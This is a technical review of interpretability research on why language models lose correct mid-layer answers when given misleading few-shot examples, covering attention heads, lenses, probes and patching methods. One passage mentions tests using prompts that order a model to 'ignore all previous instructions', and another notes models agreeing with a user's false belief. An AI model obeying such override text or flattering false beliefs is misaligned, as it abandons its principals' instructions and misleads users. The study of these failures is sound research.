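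In GPT-NeoX, removing the late attention heads lowers accuracy slightly, and removing everything after layer 32 raises it by 0.9 points, less than one standard error. There is hardly any overthinking to explain at this cut-off, so the result doesn't suggest that the MLPs are responsible instead. An earlier cut might have shown more, since the researchers' separate early-exit test for GPT-NeoX reads layer 27 and does better. The evidence that attention causes overthinking therefore comes mostly from GPT-J.

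Halawi and colleagues suggest why attention would matter. An attention head in a late layer uses the representations of earlier positions at that layer. If the positions of the examples don't encode whether a label fits its input until after the critical layer, only late heads could pass that information to the query.

### False induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text and A comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. This only works when the same token repeats, so it can't handle a query like "beet" that appears nowhere in the examples. To handle "beet", a head has to match it with an earlier "tomato", because both are plants, and then copy the label that follows "tomato".

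Halawi and colleagues call such a head a false induction head if it has three properties. It is label-attending, meaning that its attention falls on the labels in earlier examples. It is class-sensitive, so it favours labels that follow inputs of the query's own class. And it is label-promoting, in that it raises the probability of the labels it attends to. A prefix-matching score combines the two attention properties. For a head $h$, a query $x$ and examples $(x_i, y_i)$ with $L$ possible labels:

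$$PM^h = \sum_{i:\ \mathrm{same\ class}} A^h(x, y_i)\; -\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i:\ \mathrm{other\ class}} A^h(x, y_i)$$

where $A^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the query to the label of example $i$.

This illustration uses a permuted prompt with four examples and the query "beet". The attention values are invented, and where they add up to less than 1, the rest of the attention goes to other parts of the prompt.

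| Example | Attention of head 1 to the label | Attention of head 2 to the label |
|---|---|---|
| tomato: sport | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| garlic: sport | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| hockey: animal | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| horse: plant/vegetable | 0.04 | 0.20 |

There are three labels, so the second term is divided by 2. Head 1 scores 0.60 − 0.10/2 = 0.55. Head 2 gives the labels slightly more attention in total (0.80 against 0.70), but its attention doesn't depend on class, and it scores only 0.40 − 0.40/2 = 0.20. It would score zero if each class had the same number of examples, but half of the examples here are plants.

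The formula does not account for whether the labels are correct, so a head that looks up the labels of similar examples would score just as high on a prompt with correct labels, where copying them is useful. The word "false" describes the prompt, and the head may be doing the same thing in both cases.

The researchers computed the score for every head on permuted prompts from Unnatural, a toy dataset. Scores are low in the early layers and increase around the critical layers. They then set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of all its heads, to zero and tested the model on all 14 real datasets. The accuracy gap between correct and permuted examples shrank by 38.9 per cent on average, while accuracy with correct examples fell by about 1.3 points. On Financial Phrasebank, a set of sentences from financial news, the gap shrank by 32.7 per cent, compared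 with 3.9 per cent when they removed five random heads. Since they chose the heads using only Unnatural, the effect on the real datasets is good evidence that the same heads contribute to the gap across tasks.

The effect is less consistent under the milder conditions. Removing the five chosen heads shrank the gap by an average of 31.5 per cent with random labels and 15.1 per cent with half-correct labels, while removing random heads widened it. But on the hate speech dataset Ethos with half-correct labels, removing the chosen heads widened the gap by 5 per cent, and removing random heads narrowed it by 7 per cent. Percentage changes vary a lot when the gap is small, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single dataset.

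The remaining property is label promotion. Halawi and colleagues applied the final normalisation and output matrix to each head's output separately, then compared the logits of the permuted and correct labels. For the five heads, the permuted label's logit was higher by 6.5 on average, while the average difference across 100 random sets of five heads was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is harder to interpret because normalising one head's output separately scales a small vector up to standard size. In the full model, each head's output is one term in a large sum, so its effect on the final logits is likely to be much smaller than 6.5.

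### The trouble with setting things to zero

Removing the five heads left more than 60 per cent of the gap. Halawi and colleagues offer two explanations. Other components may contribute, as removing 15, 35 or 75 heads on the toy task helped more than removing five. The method may also be flawed, because setting a head's output to zero when it is normally far from zero gives the later layers inputs unlike those in training, which can itself do damage. Halawi and colleagues recommend replacing the output with its average instead.

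In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that the logit lens has the same weakness. The lens in effect sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, but the network may rely on their average as a constant. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they found a bias of 4 to 5 bits towards some tokens over others. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returns the last token the model read. Calibrated accuracy removes some of this bias when the choice is between a few labels, but it can't recover information that the lens fails to read.

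The decline in accuracy could have been a side effect of reading the layers inaccurately, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the false-example experiment with their tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. They still found overthinking, including in additional models such as BLOOM-560M.

### Error, or the task that the prompt sets?

Forty consistent examples that label plants "sport" look a lot like an instruction to use that label. On that view, the last layer's answer is right, the middle layers have not yet incorporated the examples, and the scoring key is wrong.

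Halawi and colleagues tested a version of this objection. If the model simply learns a new code for the classes, the meaning of the label words shouldn't matter. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in SST-2 with "A" and "B" and repeated the layer-by-layer reading with incorrect examples in the prompt. The middle layers did better than chance with the original words but not with the letters. So the middle layers respond to what the label words mean, and relabelling can't fully explain the result.

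The letter labels also show a weakness in the measure. Accuracy still declined in the late layers when the labels were A and B, and the researchers count this as overthinking too. But "A" is a correct label for a good review only because the researchers assigned it. A model that learns the opposite labels from its examples hasn't lost a right answer, because it never had one. Better-than-chance accuracy in the middle layers is stronger evidence of a lost answer, and it appears only when the labels carry meaning.

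Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a very similar mechanism in a task where the model is supposed to follow the examples. Their prompts contain sums that are off by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and the model should complete 3+3= with 7. Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) do this almost perfectly after eight examples. In Gemma-2 (9B), they found six heads, several of them in late layers, that attend to the answers in the examples and carry the extra +1 to the query. They replaced these heads' output with their output on a prompt of ordinary sums, which avoids the problem with zeroing. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86 per cent to 0, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the output of six random heads changed little.

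If Ye and colleagues had scored the model on ordinary addition, those heads would have looked like the cause of its errors. In both studies, late heads take a pattern from the examples and use it to replace the answer the model would otherwise give. Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. Halawi and colleagues describe a beginner who keeps calling a method by the wrong name and asks a model to continue the code. The beginner's examples are also consistent, but few users would want the model to continue the mistake. A related case is a model agreeing with a false belief that the user states. Halawi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with prompts that open with an order to ignore all previous instructions and output "NONE". GPT-NeoX did better at layer 20 than at its final layer.

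They report some overthinking even with correct examples, which doesn't fit the objection because the prompt and the scoring key agree. In this setting, stopping at the critical layer reportedly improves accuracy on a majority of datasets in every model. They suspect a mismatch between few-shot classification and the general text prediction the models were trained on. The effect must be small on average, though. They mention a net benefit for GPT2-XL from removing late layers or late attention, but in the table above that model's accuracy under correct labels drops slightly in both cases.

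Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, avoid the ambiguity by making only one example wrong. In one of their tasks, the model has to infer from the examples which arithmetic operation is meant, and without examples it can only guess. The prompt as a whole clearly supports one answer, with up to seven examples pointing to it, so following the bad example can't be explained as obeying the prompt. A single bad example still lowered accuracy by up to 58 points, and by 16 on average. When it turned a right answer wrong, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the bad example's operation 81 per cent of the time.

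### Newer models

Jiao and colleagues' results on Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters support parts of the older account. They looked for late heads whose support for the correct operation drops most when one example is wrong. Removing five of these heads improved Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on corrupted prompts by a relative 10.3 per cent. The gains were much smaller in the larger Qwen3-4B (at most 1.9 per cent) and Llama-3.1-8B (2.0 ± 1.4 per cent). Removing random heads always lowered accuracy.

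Two of their findings are harder to reconcile with late overthinking. Removing certain heads in the early and middle layers helped about as much, by up to 11.1 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. In their logit-lens readings, both operations gain probability only in the late layers, where the correct one stays ahead on average (0.39 against 0.22 at the end). These averages don't show a right answer leading at a middle layer and then losing.

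*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports the closest match to the original pattern. Its prompts contain eight examples that all share one label, such as "cat", followed by a query about a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranks "dog" above "cat" in nearly 100 per cent of cases at layers 9 to 11, but in 0 per cent by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

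But with a balanced set of labels, the figure also falls, from about 100 to 49 per cent. Liu scores only queries whose answer is "dog". If the lens happened to favour "dog" over "cat" at layers 9 to 11 whatever the input, it would produce the same near-perfect score in both conditions. Comparing the two prompts can't rule this out, since both use the same lens and target word. Calibrating against the median, as Halawi and colleagues did, would have ruled it out.

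Liu's interventions are more convincing. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs at three layers with those from a matched balanced prompt raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, almost exactly its value under the balanced prompt. Replacing MLP outputs had very little effect. These results support the view that attention is responsible, and replacing outputs is a better way to test this than zeroing them. Zeroing the most suspicious heads didn't help, and it lowered accuracy under balanced labels. Other heads apparently make up for the missing ones, so the success with five heads in GPT-J may not generalise.

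Liu also argues that false induction heads can't explain another result. When the examples carry five different nonsense words as labels, 42 to 67 per cent of the probability goes to those five words and less than 0.2 per cent to "dog", although there is no single wrong label to copy. This result rules out a head that copies only one token, but it seems compatible with the definition Halawi and colleagues gave. Their prefix-matching score sums attention over many labels, and a head that attends to several words would promote them all.

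Researchers don't fully agree on whether newer models adopt flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which tested up to eight examples, inverted labels lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but never overrode what the label words mean. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model did learn flipped sentiment labels for financial texts, but needed many more examples than it did to take on a persona. The number of examples may explain most of the disagreement, as Halawi and colleagues used up to 40. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that Mamba2, an architecture without attention, also learns new label mappings from examples, so the ability doesn't depend on attention heads alone.

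*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how Qwen3-4B and two other small models label sentences. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each example's sentence into the position of its label. Later heads match the query's class against these entries and copy the labels that fit, so they are in effect induction heads that match on class. They sit late because they have nothing to match until the middle layers have written the classes. Qwen3-4B has about ninety of these later heads, and removing any single one barely changes the answer. Gao and Gao replaced head outputs with averages, as Halawi and colleagues had recommended.

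They also measured how strongly a model follows its examples and how strongly it follows the meaning of the label words. Each prompt exists in two versions, one with natural labels and one with the labels exchanged. The margin is the log-probability of the label that the examples call for, minus that of the other label. If $R$ is the part of the margin due to the examples and $P$ the part due to word meaning, then

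$$M_{natural} = R + P, \qquad M_{flipped} = R - P$$

because exchanging the labels turns word meaning against the examples. The two measured margins therefore give both parts.

| Qwen3 base model | $R$ (examples) | $P$ (word meaning) | Margin with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

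The two influences cancel out in the smallest model, but the examples have the stronger influence in the largest, with odds of about $e^{1.05}$, or 2.9 to 1, in favour of the flipped label. Both influences grow with model size, and that of the examples grows faster. Halawi and colleagues would score the flipped label as an error, so the 8B model would do worse than the 0.6B model by their measure, even though it is better at learning from a prompt.

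## When an answer inside the model is readable and when it is usable

The claim that a model had the right answer and then lost it rests on a reading from a middle layer. In Kaya and colleagues' image networks the reading came from an internal classifier, and in Halawi and colleagues' experiments it came from the logit lens. Getting from the reading to the claim takes three premises:

1. The hidden state really contained the answer that the reading gives.
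2. The model's own later layers could have used it.
3. Those later layers caused the loss.

Each premise can fail even if the ones before it are true. A classifier may pick out the digit 5 in a form that no later layer uses, in which case the model had no usable answer to lose. Or the state may contain a usable 5 together with a stronger 6 that the classifier misses. The mistake then happened in an earlier layer, and the late layers only reveal it. This could be the case in GPT-J, where more than half of the accuracy gap due to false examples was already present at layer 16.

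Only an intervention, such as removing late attention heads, can show that later layers caused the model to lose the correct answer. Reading the model's internal states can give some evidence of whether the answer was there and whether the model could have used it, but the common methods differ considerably in how much they show.

### What a linear probe can find

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train from outside to recover a label from a hidden state. Chen and colleagues trained one for every layer, separately for each model and each family of programs. The probe multiplies the last position's state by a matrix, adds a constant for each class and applies softmax:

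$$\Phi_P^{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W^{\ell}h^{\ell} + b^{\ell}\big)$$

The probe has eleven classes, one for each digit and one for "none of these". The training examples for the extra class are programs of the same kind whose results have more than one digit. Without this class, the probe would have to predict a digit at every layer, even where the state carries hardly any information about the answer, and it would sometimes be correct by chance. The training programs don't appear in the evaluation, so a probe can't score well by memorising them.

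A probe that does well on new programs shows that the state contains enough information to work out the answer. It doesn't show that the model has worked it out. Chen and colleagues kept the probe linear to limit how much of the work it can do itself, but linear functions can add. Suppose an early state contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which the model has yet to add together. A probe can give each digit $k$ the score

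$$k(a+b) - \frac{k^2}{2}$$

which is linear in $a$ and $b$. For $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the digits 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe answers 5. It finds every other sum up to 9 in the same way, because the score peaks where $k$ equals $a + b$. Here the probe did the addition and the model didn't. Subtraction works just as well, and much of the benchmark's arithmetic consists of additions and subtractions.

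The usual safeguard is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, then compare its accuracy with that of the real probe. For these programs, one could assign a random digit to each pair of starting values. If the control probe recovered this digit from new programs almost as well as the real probe recovers the answer, the real probe's success would be weak evidence about what the model computes. Chen and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang in support of their eleventh class, but they report no such control.

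The uneven spread of the benchmark's answers over the ten digits can also help a probe. A probe that has learned only which digit is most common in its family of programs will get some answers right before the model has computed anything.

A successful probe supports only the weak claim that the answer was readable inside the model. It doesn't show whether later layers could have used the answer, and neither do Kaya and colleagues' internal classifiers.

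### Two lenses and a changing format

A correct digit from the logit lens is stronger evidence, because the model would have printed that digit if the computation had stopped at that layer. In that sense the answer was usable. But the lens decodes every layer as if it used the last layer's format, and the same information can take different forms at different layers.

Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. For every pair of layers in Pythia-12B, they compared how the components of the hidden state vary together across texts. After excluding two dimensions with extreme values, which first appear at layer 4, they found that the similarity falls smoothly as the layers get further apart. The last layer often differs sharply even from the layers just below it. On a sample text, the logit lens gives no interpretable prediction for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while a lens that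 corrects for drift gives one earlier. Someone using only the logit lens might conclude that the model forms its prediction at layer 21, when perhaps only the format changes there.

Their correction, the tuned lens, puts a learned translation in front of the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}\big(A_{\ell}h^{\ell} + b_{\ell}\big)$$

The vector $b_{\ell}$ represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_{\ell}$ converts layer $\ell$'s format to the last layer's. A translation learned for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, which grows as the formats diverge.

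For claims about overthinking, the training target matters more than the formula. Researchers train a probe on the true answers, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens's translation to reproduce the model's own final output on general text. That training doesn't reward the lens for finding a right answer that the model doesn't output. So when the lens shows higher accuracy at the middle layers than at the last, as it did when they repeated the false-example experiment, the training is an unlikely cause. But a right answer that never appears through the tuned lens may still have been in the model, because the lens may learn that certain middle-layer patterns usually lead to a certain final word, and so show an error before the model's output is settled.

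Belrose and colleagues also looked for the directions in the hidden state that most influence the tuned lens, then removed them from the model's hidden states. These directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too, which is some evidence that later layers use what the lens reads. However, this result is an average over ordinary text, while a claim of overthinking is about particular runs in which something went wrong.

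### Moving a state into another prompt

A more direct way to test whether later layers can use a hidden state is to insert it into a run without the rest of its original text. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized this method in *Patchscopes*. They run a model on a source prompt and save the hidden state at one position and layer. They may transform this state, for instance to fit a different model. Then they run a model on another text, the target prompt, and replace the state at one position in a chosen layer with the saved one. The model completes the run, and its output shows how the remaining layers used the inserted state.

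Both lenses are special cases. The logit lens moves a state directly to the last layer without changing it, and the tuned lens does the same after a learned translation. Moving the state into a different prompt and running the remaining layers allows much more. One target prompt lists random words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, so the natural continuation is to repeat whatever comes last. With the saved state in the last position, this prompt recovered the model's eventual next word better than either lens from layer 10 upwards, in all four models that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested.

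Another experiment followed the last word of "Alexander the Great" through the early layers. When the model had to describe the entity in the state saved at each layer, it first gave specific but wrong answers, Great Britain and then the Great Depression. It described the king only at a later layer.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the extra computation in the remaining layers can add information that the state didn't contain. For example, if a saved state for "France" replaces X in their target prompt "The capital of X is" and the model continues with "Paris", the state may have contained only "France", since the later layers can supply the capital. The source prompt can't provide further help, because only the one vector is transferred from it. A correct output is therefore better evidence that later layers could use the state than that the state already contained the answer.

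The method used no training data, but it did significantly better than trained probes on six of twelve tasks of factual and commonsense knowledge, and about as well on five. The model's own layers can evidently recover information that a linear probe misses. The model may also fail to use information in its layers during an ordinary run. On questions that need two factual steps, it answered 19.57 per cent correctly by itself, and 50 per cent when Ghandeharioun and colleagues used patching to connect the steps.

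### Availability, readiness and context-stripped decoding

Chen and colleagues combined a linear probe with a transfer of this kind to test each hidden state in two ways. An answer has availability at a layer, meaning it is readable from outside the model, if the probe recovers it from the hidden state there. It has readiness, meaning the model can use it, if the model's own remaining layers can decode it from that state after the original context is removed.

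The test of readiness is context-stripped decoding, or CSD. For the program with `a` and `b` from the first section, where the right answer is 5, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, with the program, and save the last position's hidden state after layer $\ell$.
2. Start a new run on a prompt that contains only the question, `# The value of result is "`. After layer $\ell$, replace the last position's state with the saved one.
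3. Run the remaining layers. Attention can now reach only the few tokens of the question.
4. Apply the final normalisation and the output matrix. This gives the patched logits, $z_{patch}$.
5. Run the question by itself, with nothing replaced, to get the baseline logits, $z_{base}$, and subtract them.
6. Apply softmax to the differences. The class with the highest probability is the CSD answer for layer $\ell$.

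In short:

$$\Phi_C^{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{patch}^{\ell} - z_{base}\big)$$

As with the probe, there are eleven classes, one for each digit and one for all other tokens. For each program, a model with 28 layers needs 29 runs on the question, one per layer and one for the baseline.

The subtraction is necessary because the question alone makes some digits more likely than others. Without a program, the model gives 1 a much higher probability than other digits, and its most likely digit is typically about fifteen times as probable as its least likely. The invented numbers below show how this can distort the result. They cover only three digits, and 1 starts about fifteen times as probable as 6.

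| Digit | Baseline logit | Patched logit | Difference | Probability without subtraction | Probability with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The saved state raises the logit of 5 by 2.6 and that of 1 by only 1.2. But the logit of 1 started 2.0 higher, so it is still the highest after patching. Subtracting the baseline removes that initial difference and shows that 5 has the largest increase.

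Subtracting logits has the same effect as dividing each patched probability by its baseline probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. CSD therefore identifies the digit that the saved state promotes most, which need not be the digit the model would print. In the example, the model would print 1. CSD's measure is reasonable, but it is weaker than Chen and colleagues' description of it, "the model can produce the answer from this state".

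### The gap between readable and usable

Three quantities summarise the two readings. The first probe-correct layer, FPCL, is the first layer at which the probe gives the right answer. The first joint-correct layer, FJC, is the first at which the probe and CSD both give it. The interval between them is brewing, in which the answer is readable but not yet usable:

$$\Delta_{brew} = \mathrm{FJC} - \mathrm{FPCL}$$

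In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, FPCL comes at 14 per cent of the model's depth on average and FJC at 50 per cent (roughly layers 4 and 14 of 28). Brewing lasts 10.7 layers on average, or 38 per cent of the depth. This differs slightly from the 36-point gap between the two averages because runs that never reach FJC count towards the average FPCL but have no brewing length. Across all 16 models in the study, which range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, brewing takes between 24 and 42 per cent of the depth.

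Chen and colleagues count an answer as lost only if the run reached FJC, whereas Kaya and colleagues' definition requires only one correct reading. If the later layers could never have used what the probe found, Chen and colleagues count the run as a different kind of failure.

The benchmark has six families of programs. In Value Tracking a value passes unchanged through functions or containers, and Computing consists of arithmetic steps. Conditional programs choose a branch, while Function Call programs change a value inside nested functions. Loop and Loop-unrolled contain the same repeated updates, written with a loop or line by line. The figures are percentages of model depth, averaged over the 16 models:

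| Task family | FPCL | FJC | Brewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Tracking | 10.0 | 52.2 | 43.0 |
| Computing | 19.0 | 45.0 | 30.1 |
| Conditional | 17.2 | 49.6 | 34.1 |
| Function Call | 18.5 | 48.4 | 33.3 |
| Loop | 11.8 | 42.0 | 32.9 |
| Loop-unrolled | 15.8 | 43.4 | 31.2 |

Value Tracking involves no arithmetic, yet of the tasks, its answers become readable earliest and usable latest. If brewing were the time a model needs to calculate the answer, it should be shortest here. One possible explanation is that attention brings digits from the program to the last position within the first few layers. The answer is one of those digits, so a probe trained on many such programs can often pick it out before the model has established which digit the question is about. Chen and colleagues describe brewing as a period in which the answer already exists in the representation. For some programs, the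 representation may instead contain only the information needed to work out the answer, as with the probe that adds.

### How reliable the two landmarks are

FJC requires a correct probe, so it can never come before FPCL. This makes it partly true by definition that answers become readable before they become usable, and only the length of the gap is informative. It would be fairer to compare FPCL with the first layer where CSD is correct, whether or not the probe is also correct there. Either could then come first, since the model's own layers sometimes succeed where a linear probe fails. In the sample runs that Chen and colleagues plot, the probe is correct several layers before CSD, but a few chosen runs can't show how often this happens.

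Both landmarks also record a first success, so lucky guesses make them earlier. Chen and colleagues fitted probes for 96 combinations of model and task. In the first 15 per cent of the layers, average accuracy ranges from 0.20 to 0.72 across these combinations. Even with an accuracy of 0.20 at each of four layers, a probe would be right at least once for 59 per cent of programs ($1 - 0.8^4$) if its errors at different layers were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the errors surely aren't independent and the true figure will be lower. Still, an FPCL at layer 3 or 4 of a single run may be only a lucky guess.

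The average probability that the probes assign to the right digit starts near 0.1, the level of chance, and rises through the region where the average FPCL lies, so some information about the answer seems to appear there. Chen and colleagues retrained the probes for one task with a different procedure over 200 passes. Accuracy settled after about 25 passes in the deepest layers and stayed low throughout in the early ones, so insufficient training doesn't explain why early layers look uninformative. Even at the best layer, probes average only 80 per cent accuracy, with 94 per cent on Value Tracking and 63 per cent on Function Call.

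Chen and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the average landmarks by resampling the programs. The intervals are very narrow, at most 0.5 per cent of depth to either side. They reflect the variation between samples of programs, but not any tendency to register lucky early hits, because that would affect every resample equally.

A stricter test requires the probe and CSD to both be right for several layers in a row. Of the runs that had an FJC, 83.9 per cent still have one when two layers are required, and 74.6 per cent when three are. About a quarter of the runs counted as reaching a usable answer therefore never had both right for three consecutive layers, although some may have reached it too near the top for three layers to remain. Average brewing length stays at around ten layers under either requirement, so the averages are less sensitive to the requirement than the label on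 any one run.

CSD has its own problem, because the state does not naturally occur in the stripped prompt. It formed at the end of a whole program, but the layers above now process it after only a handful of tokens, at a much earlier position. Chen and colleagues do not correct for the change of position. If CSD gives a wrong digit, the answer may not have been ready, or the layers may have handled an unfamiliar combination badly.

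They therefore ran a version without transfer. The original prompt stays in place, but from a chosen layer upwards the question's tokens can't attend to the program. Accuracy at each layer follows nearly the same curve as with CSD, with an average correlation of 0.978. They also tried three other wordings of the stripped prompt, which gave an average correlation of 0.971 with the original wording.

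These checks make it unlikely that readiness generally rises with depth just because of one strange prompt. They are less informative about individual runs, because a correlation between two curves ignores differences in level. For example, accuracies of 10, 20, 50 and 80 per cent correlate perfectly with 5, 10, 25 and 40 per cent. Two versions of the test could agree this well and still place FJC at different layers for many programs. The blocked version is also somewhat easier, because the question's other tokens retain any information they received from the program before the cut.

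Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the model can give the answer. In a separate transfer experiment with a neutral prompt and no subtraction, states from the FJC layer led the model to print the right digit in only 20 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

Failing the test also doesn't mean that the model can't give the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 7,605 runs have an FPCL but no FJC, and 1,395 of these (18 per cent) still end in the right answer. The share is 41 per cent in Value Tracking. In Function Call it is 11 per cent, which is about what random guessing would produce. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of these outputs depend on the original context, or on a route that the stripped run doesn't reproduce. This is plausible for the middle layers, because CSD transfers only the last position's state, and the answer may be at another token position until a late attention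 head copies it to the last one.

But it doesn't explain what happens at the final layer, where CSD gives the right digit for only 28.4 per cent of these correct runs. No attention remains after the final layer, so the missing program can't matter there. The patched logits are the model's own output logits, and in these runs the right digit has the highest logit. If the procedure works as described, only the subtraction or the pooling of all other tokens into one class can change the result. The model's real output includes any preference for certain digits that comes from the question, and CSD removes that preference. Programs whose answer is 1 are the most likely to be affected, because the subtraction takes the most away from that digit. Chen and colleagues found that the proportions of successes and failures shift when they leave the subtraction out. Breaking that shift down by answer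 digit would show how many runs the subtraction puts in the wrong category.

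## Testing the failure categories by intervention

A probe and a transfer test show what a hidden state contains, but not why a run failed. Chen and colleagues therefore changed hidden states and component outputs in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and checked whether the answers changed. They sort runs into four categories, depending on how a run ends and whether it reaches FJC, the first layer where the probe and CSD are both right. Resolved runs reach FJC and end in the correct answer, while Overprocessed runs reach it but end in a wrong one. Misresolved runs never reach FJC and settle on one digit, usually a wrong one. Unresolved runs never reach it either, and they don't settle on a digit. The interventions mainly concern Overprocessed and Unresolved runs, with Resolved runs as controls.

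### What an intervention has to show

Suppose the right answer is 5, the state at layer 12 passes both tests, and the model prints 6. "Later layers caused the error" then combines three claims. The first is that the layer-12 state is sufficient, meaning the model's remaining layers can produce 5 from it. The second is that some late component causes the error by pushing 6 ahead of 5. The third is that removing this component's contribution restores the 5 without spoiling runs that were already right. Copying the layer-12 state into another prompt tests only the first claim, because it doesn't involve the late component.

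*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test necessity by ablation (removing the component) and sufficiency by patching. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching one component can flip a decision even though removing any single component doesn't. This is because the components are redundant. If three late components all push the model towards 6, removing one leaves the other two, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the removed component had no influence.

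*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore looks for three results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. It also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control. Removing five false induction heads from GPT-J came fairly close to this standard, since it narrowed the gap due to false examples on new datasets and reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were correct.

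### Transferring states from around FJC

For each run with an FJC, Chen and colleagues saved the state at the last position at six layers, from eight layers before FJC to four layers after it. They inserted each state into the prompt `# The value of x is "`, ran the remaining layers and took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, without CSD's baseline subtraction. The table gives the percentage of transfers that produced the right digit.

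| Task family | Before FJC (average of three layers) | At FJC | After FJC (average of two layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Tracking | 5.1 | 31.5 | 50.9 |
| Computing | 5.6 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| Conditional | 17.2 | 43.9 | 50.5 |
| Function Call | 4.9 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| Loop | 9.9 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
| Loop-unrolled | 13.3 | 31.7 | 32.2 |

Success ranges from 3 to 18 per cent at the individual layers before FJC, and it is 21.2 points higher on average at FJC. The researchers argue that this rise doesn't follow from the definition of FJC because the prompt and the decoding differ from CSD's, but the two prompts differ by one word. Since FJC depends on a correct CSD answer, aligning the runs at that layer would produce a jump in almost any test that resembles CSD.

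The height of the jump is more informative. Even at FJC, most transfers fail, so the states are only weakly sufficient for the answer. The figures also pool runs that ended correctly with runs that didn't. Separate curves would show whether the transferable answer fades in the later layers of Overprocessed runs, as overthinking predicts.

### Blending the FJC state into a later layer

For Overprocessed runs, the researchers mixed the state at FJC, layer $\ell$, into the state $k$ layers further up in the same run:

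$$\tilde{h}^{\ell+k} = 0.7\,h^{\ell+k} + 0.3\,h^{\ell}$$

With $k = 2$, the intervention restored the right answer in an average of 47.8 per cent of Overprocessed runs. The sample was 50 Overprocessed and 25 Resolved runs per task, though some runs dropped out because the target layer would have been past the model's last layer.

| Task family | Restored, $k=2$ | Restored, $k=4$ | Restored, $k=6$ | Controls still right, $k=2$ | Controls still right, $k=6$ |
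|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Tracking | 67.3 | 41.3 | 35.1 | 96.0 | 44.4 |
| Computing | 39.6 | 29.2 | 22.2 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| Conditional | 52.2 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 92.0 | 50.0 |
| Function Call | 36.7 | 36.2 | 20.0 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
| Loop | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.2 | 68.0 | 34.8 |
| Loop-unrolled | 44.9 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 76.0 | 16.7 |

Replacing the later state entirely with the FJC state restored only 10.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in norm, the length of the vector. Hidden states grow longer towards the top of the model, so the FJC state is too short relative to what the later blocks add. When they scaled it to match the length of the state it replaced, recovery rose to 31.5 per cent. Length therefore seems to matter, but it can't explain everything, because the blend recovered still more.

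There is another way to describe the blend. The later state in the same run is the FJC state plus everything that the layers in between have added. If we call this addition $u$, then $h^{\ell+k} = h^{\ell} + u$, and the blend becomes

$$\tilde{h}^{\ell+k} = 0.7\,(h^{\ell} + u) + 0.3\,h^{\ell} = h^{\ell} + 0.7\,u$$

Since the FJC state was already there, the intervention in effect removes 30 per cent of what the next $k$ layers wrote at the last position, and full replacement removes all of it. This makes the experiment a more direct test of damage than its description suggests. Weakening two layers' updates by 30 per cent corrected nearly half of the runs, but removing the updates completely corrected only a tenth, so those two layers probably also contribute something necessary.

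However, the wrong digit usually takes the lead in later layers than these. In the 84 runs analysed with the logit lens, FJC comes at about layer 8 on average, while the median reversal is at layer 22. With $k = 2$, the blend in a typical run of this kind would weaken layers 9 and 10 and leave layers 22 to 27 at full strength. If the output is then right, the last layers don't overturn every right answer that reaches them. Whether they overturn one may depend on how far ahead the right digit is when it reaches them.

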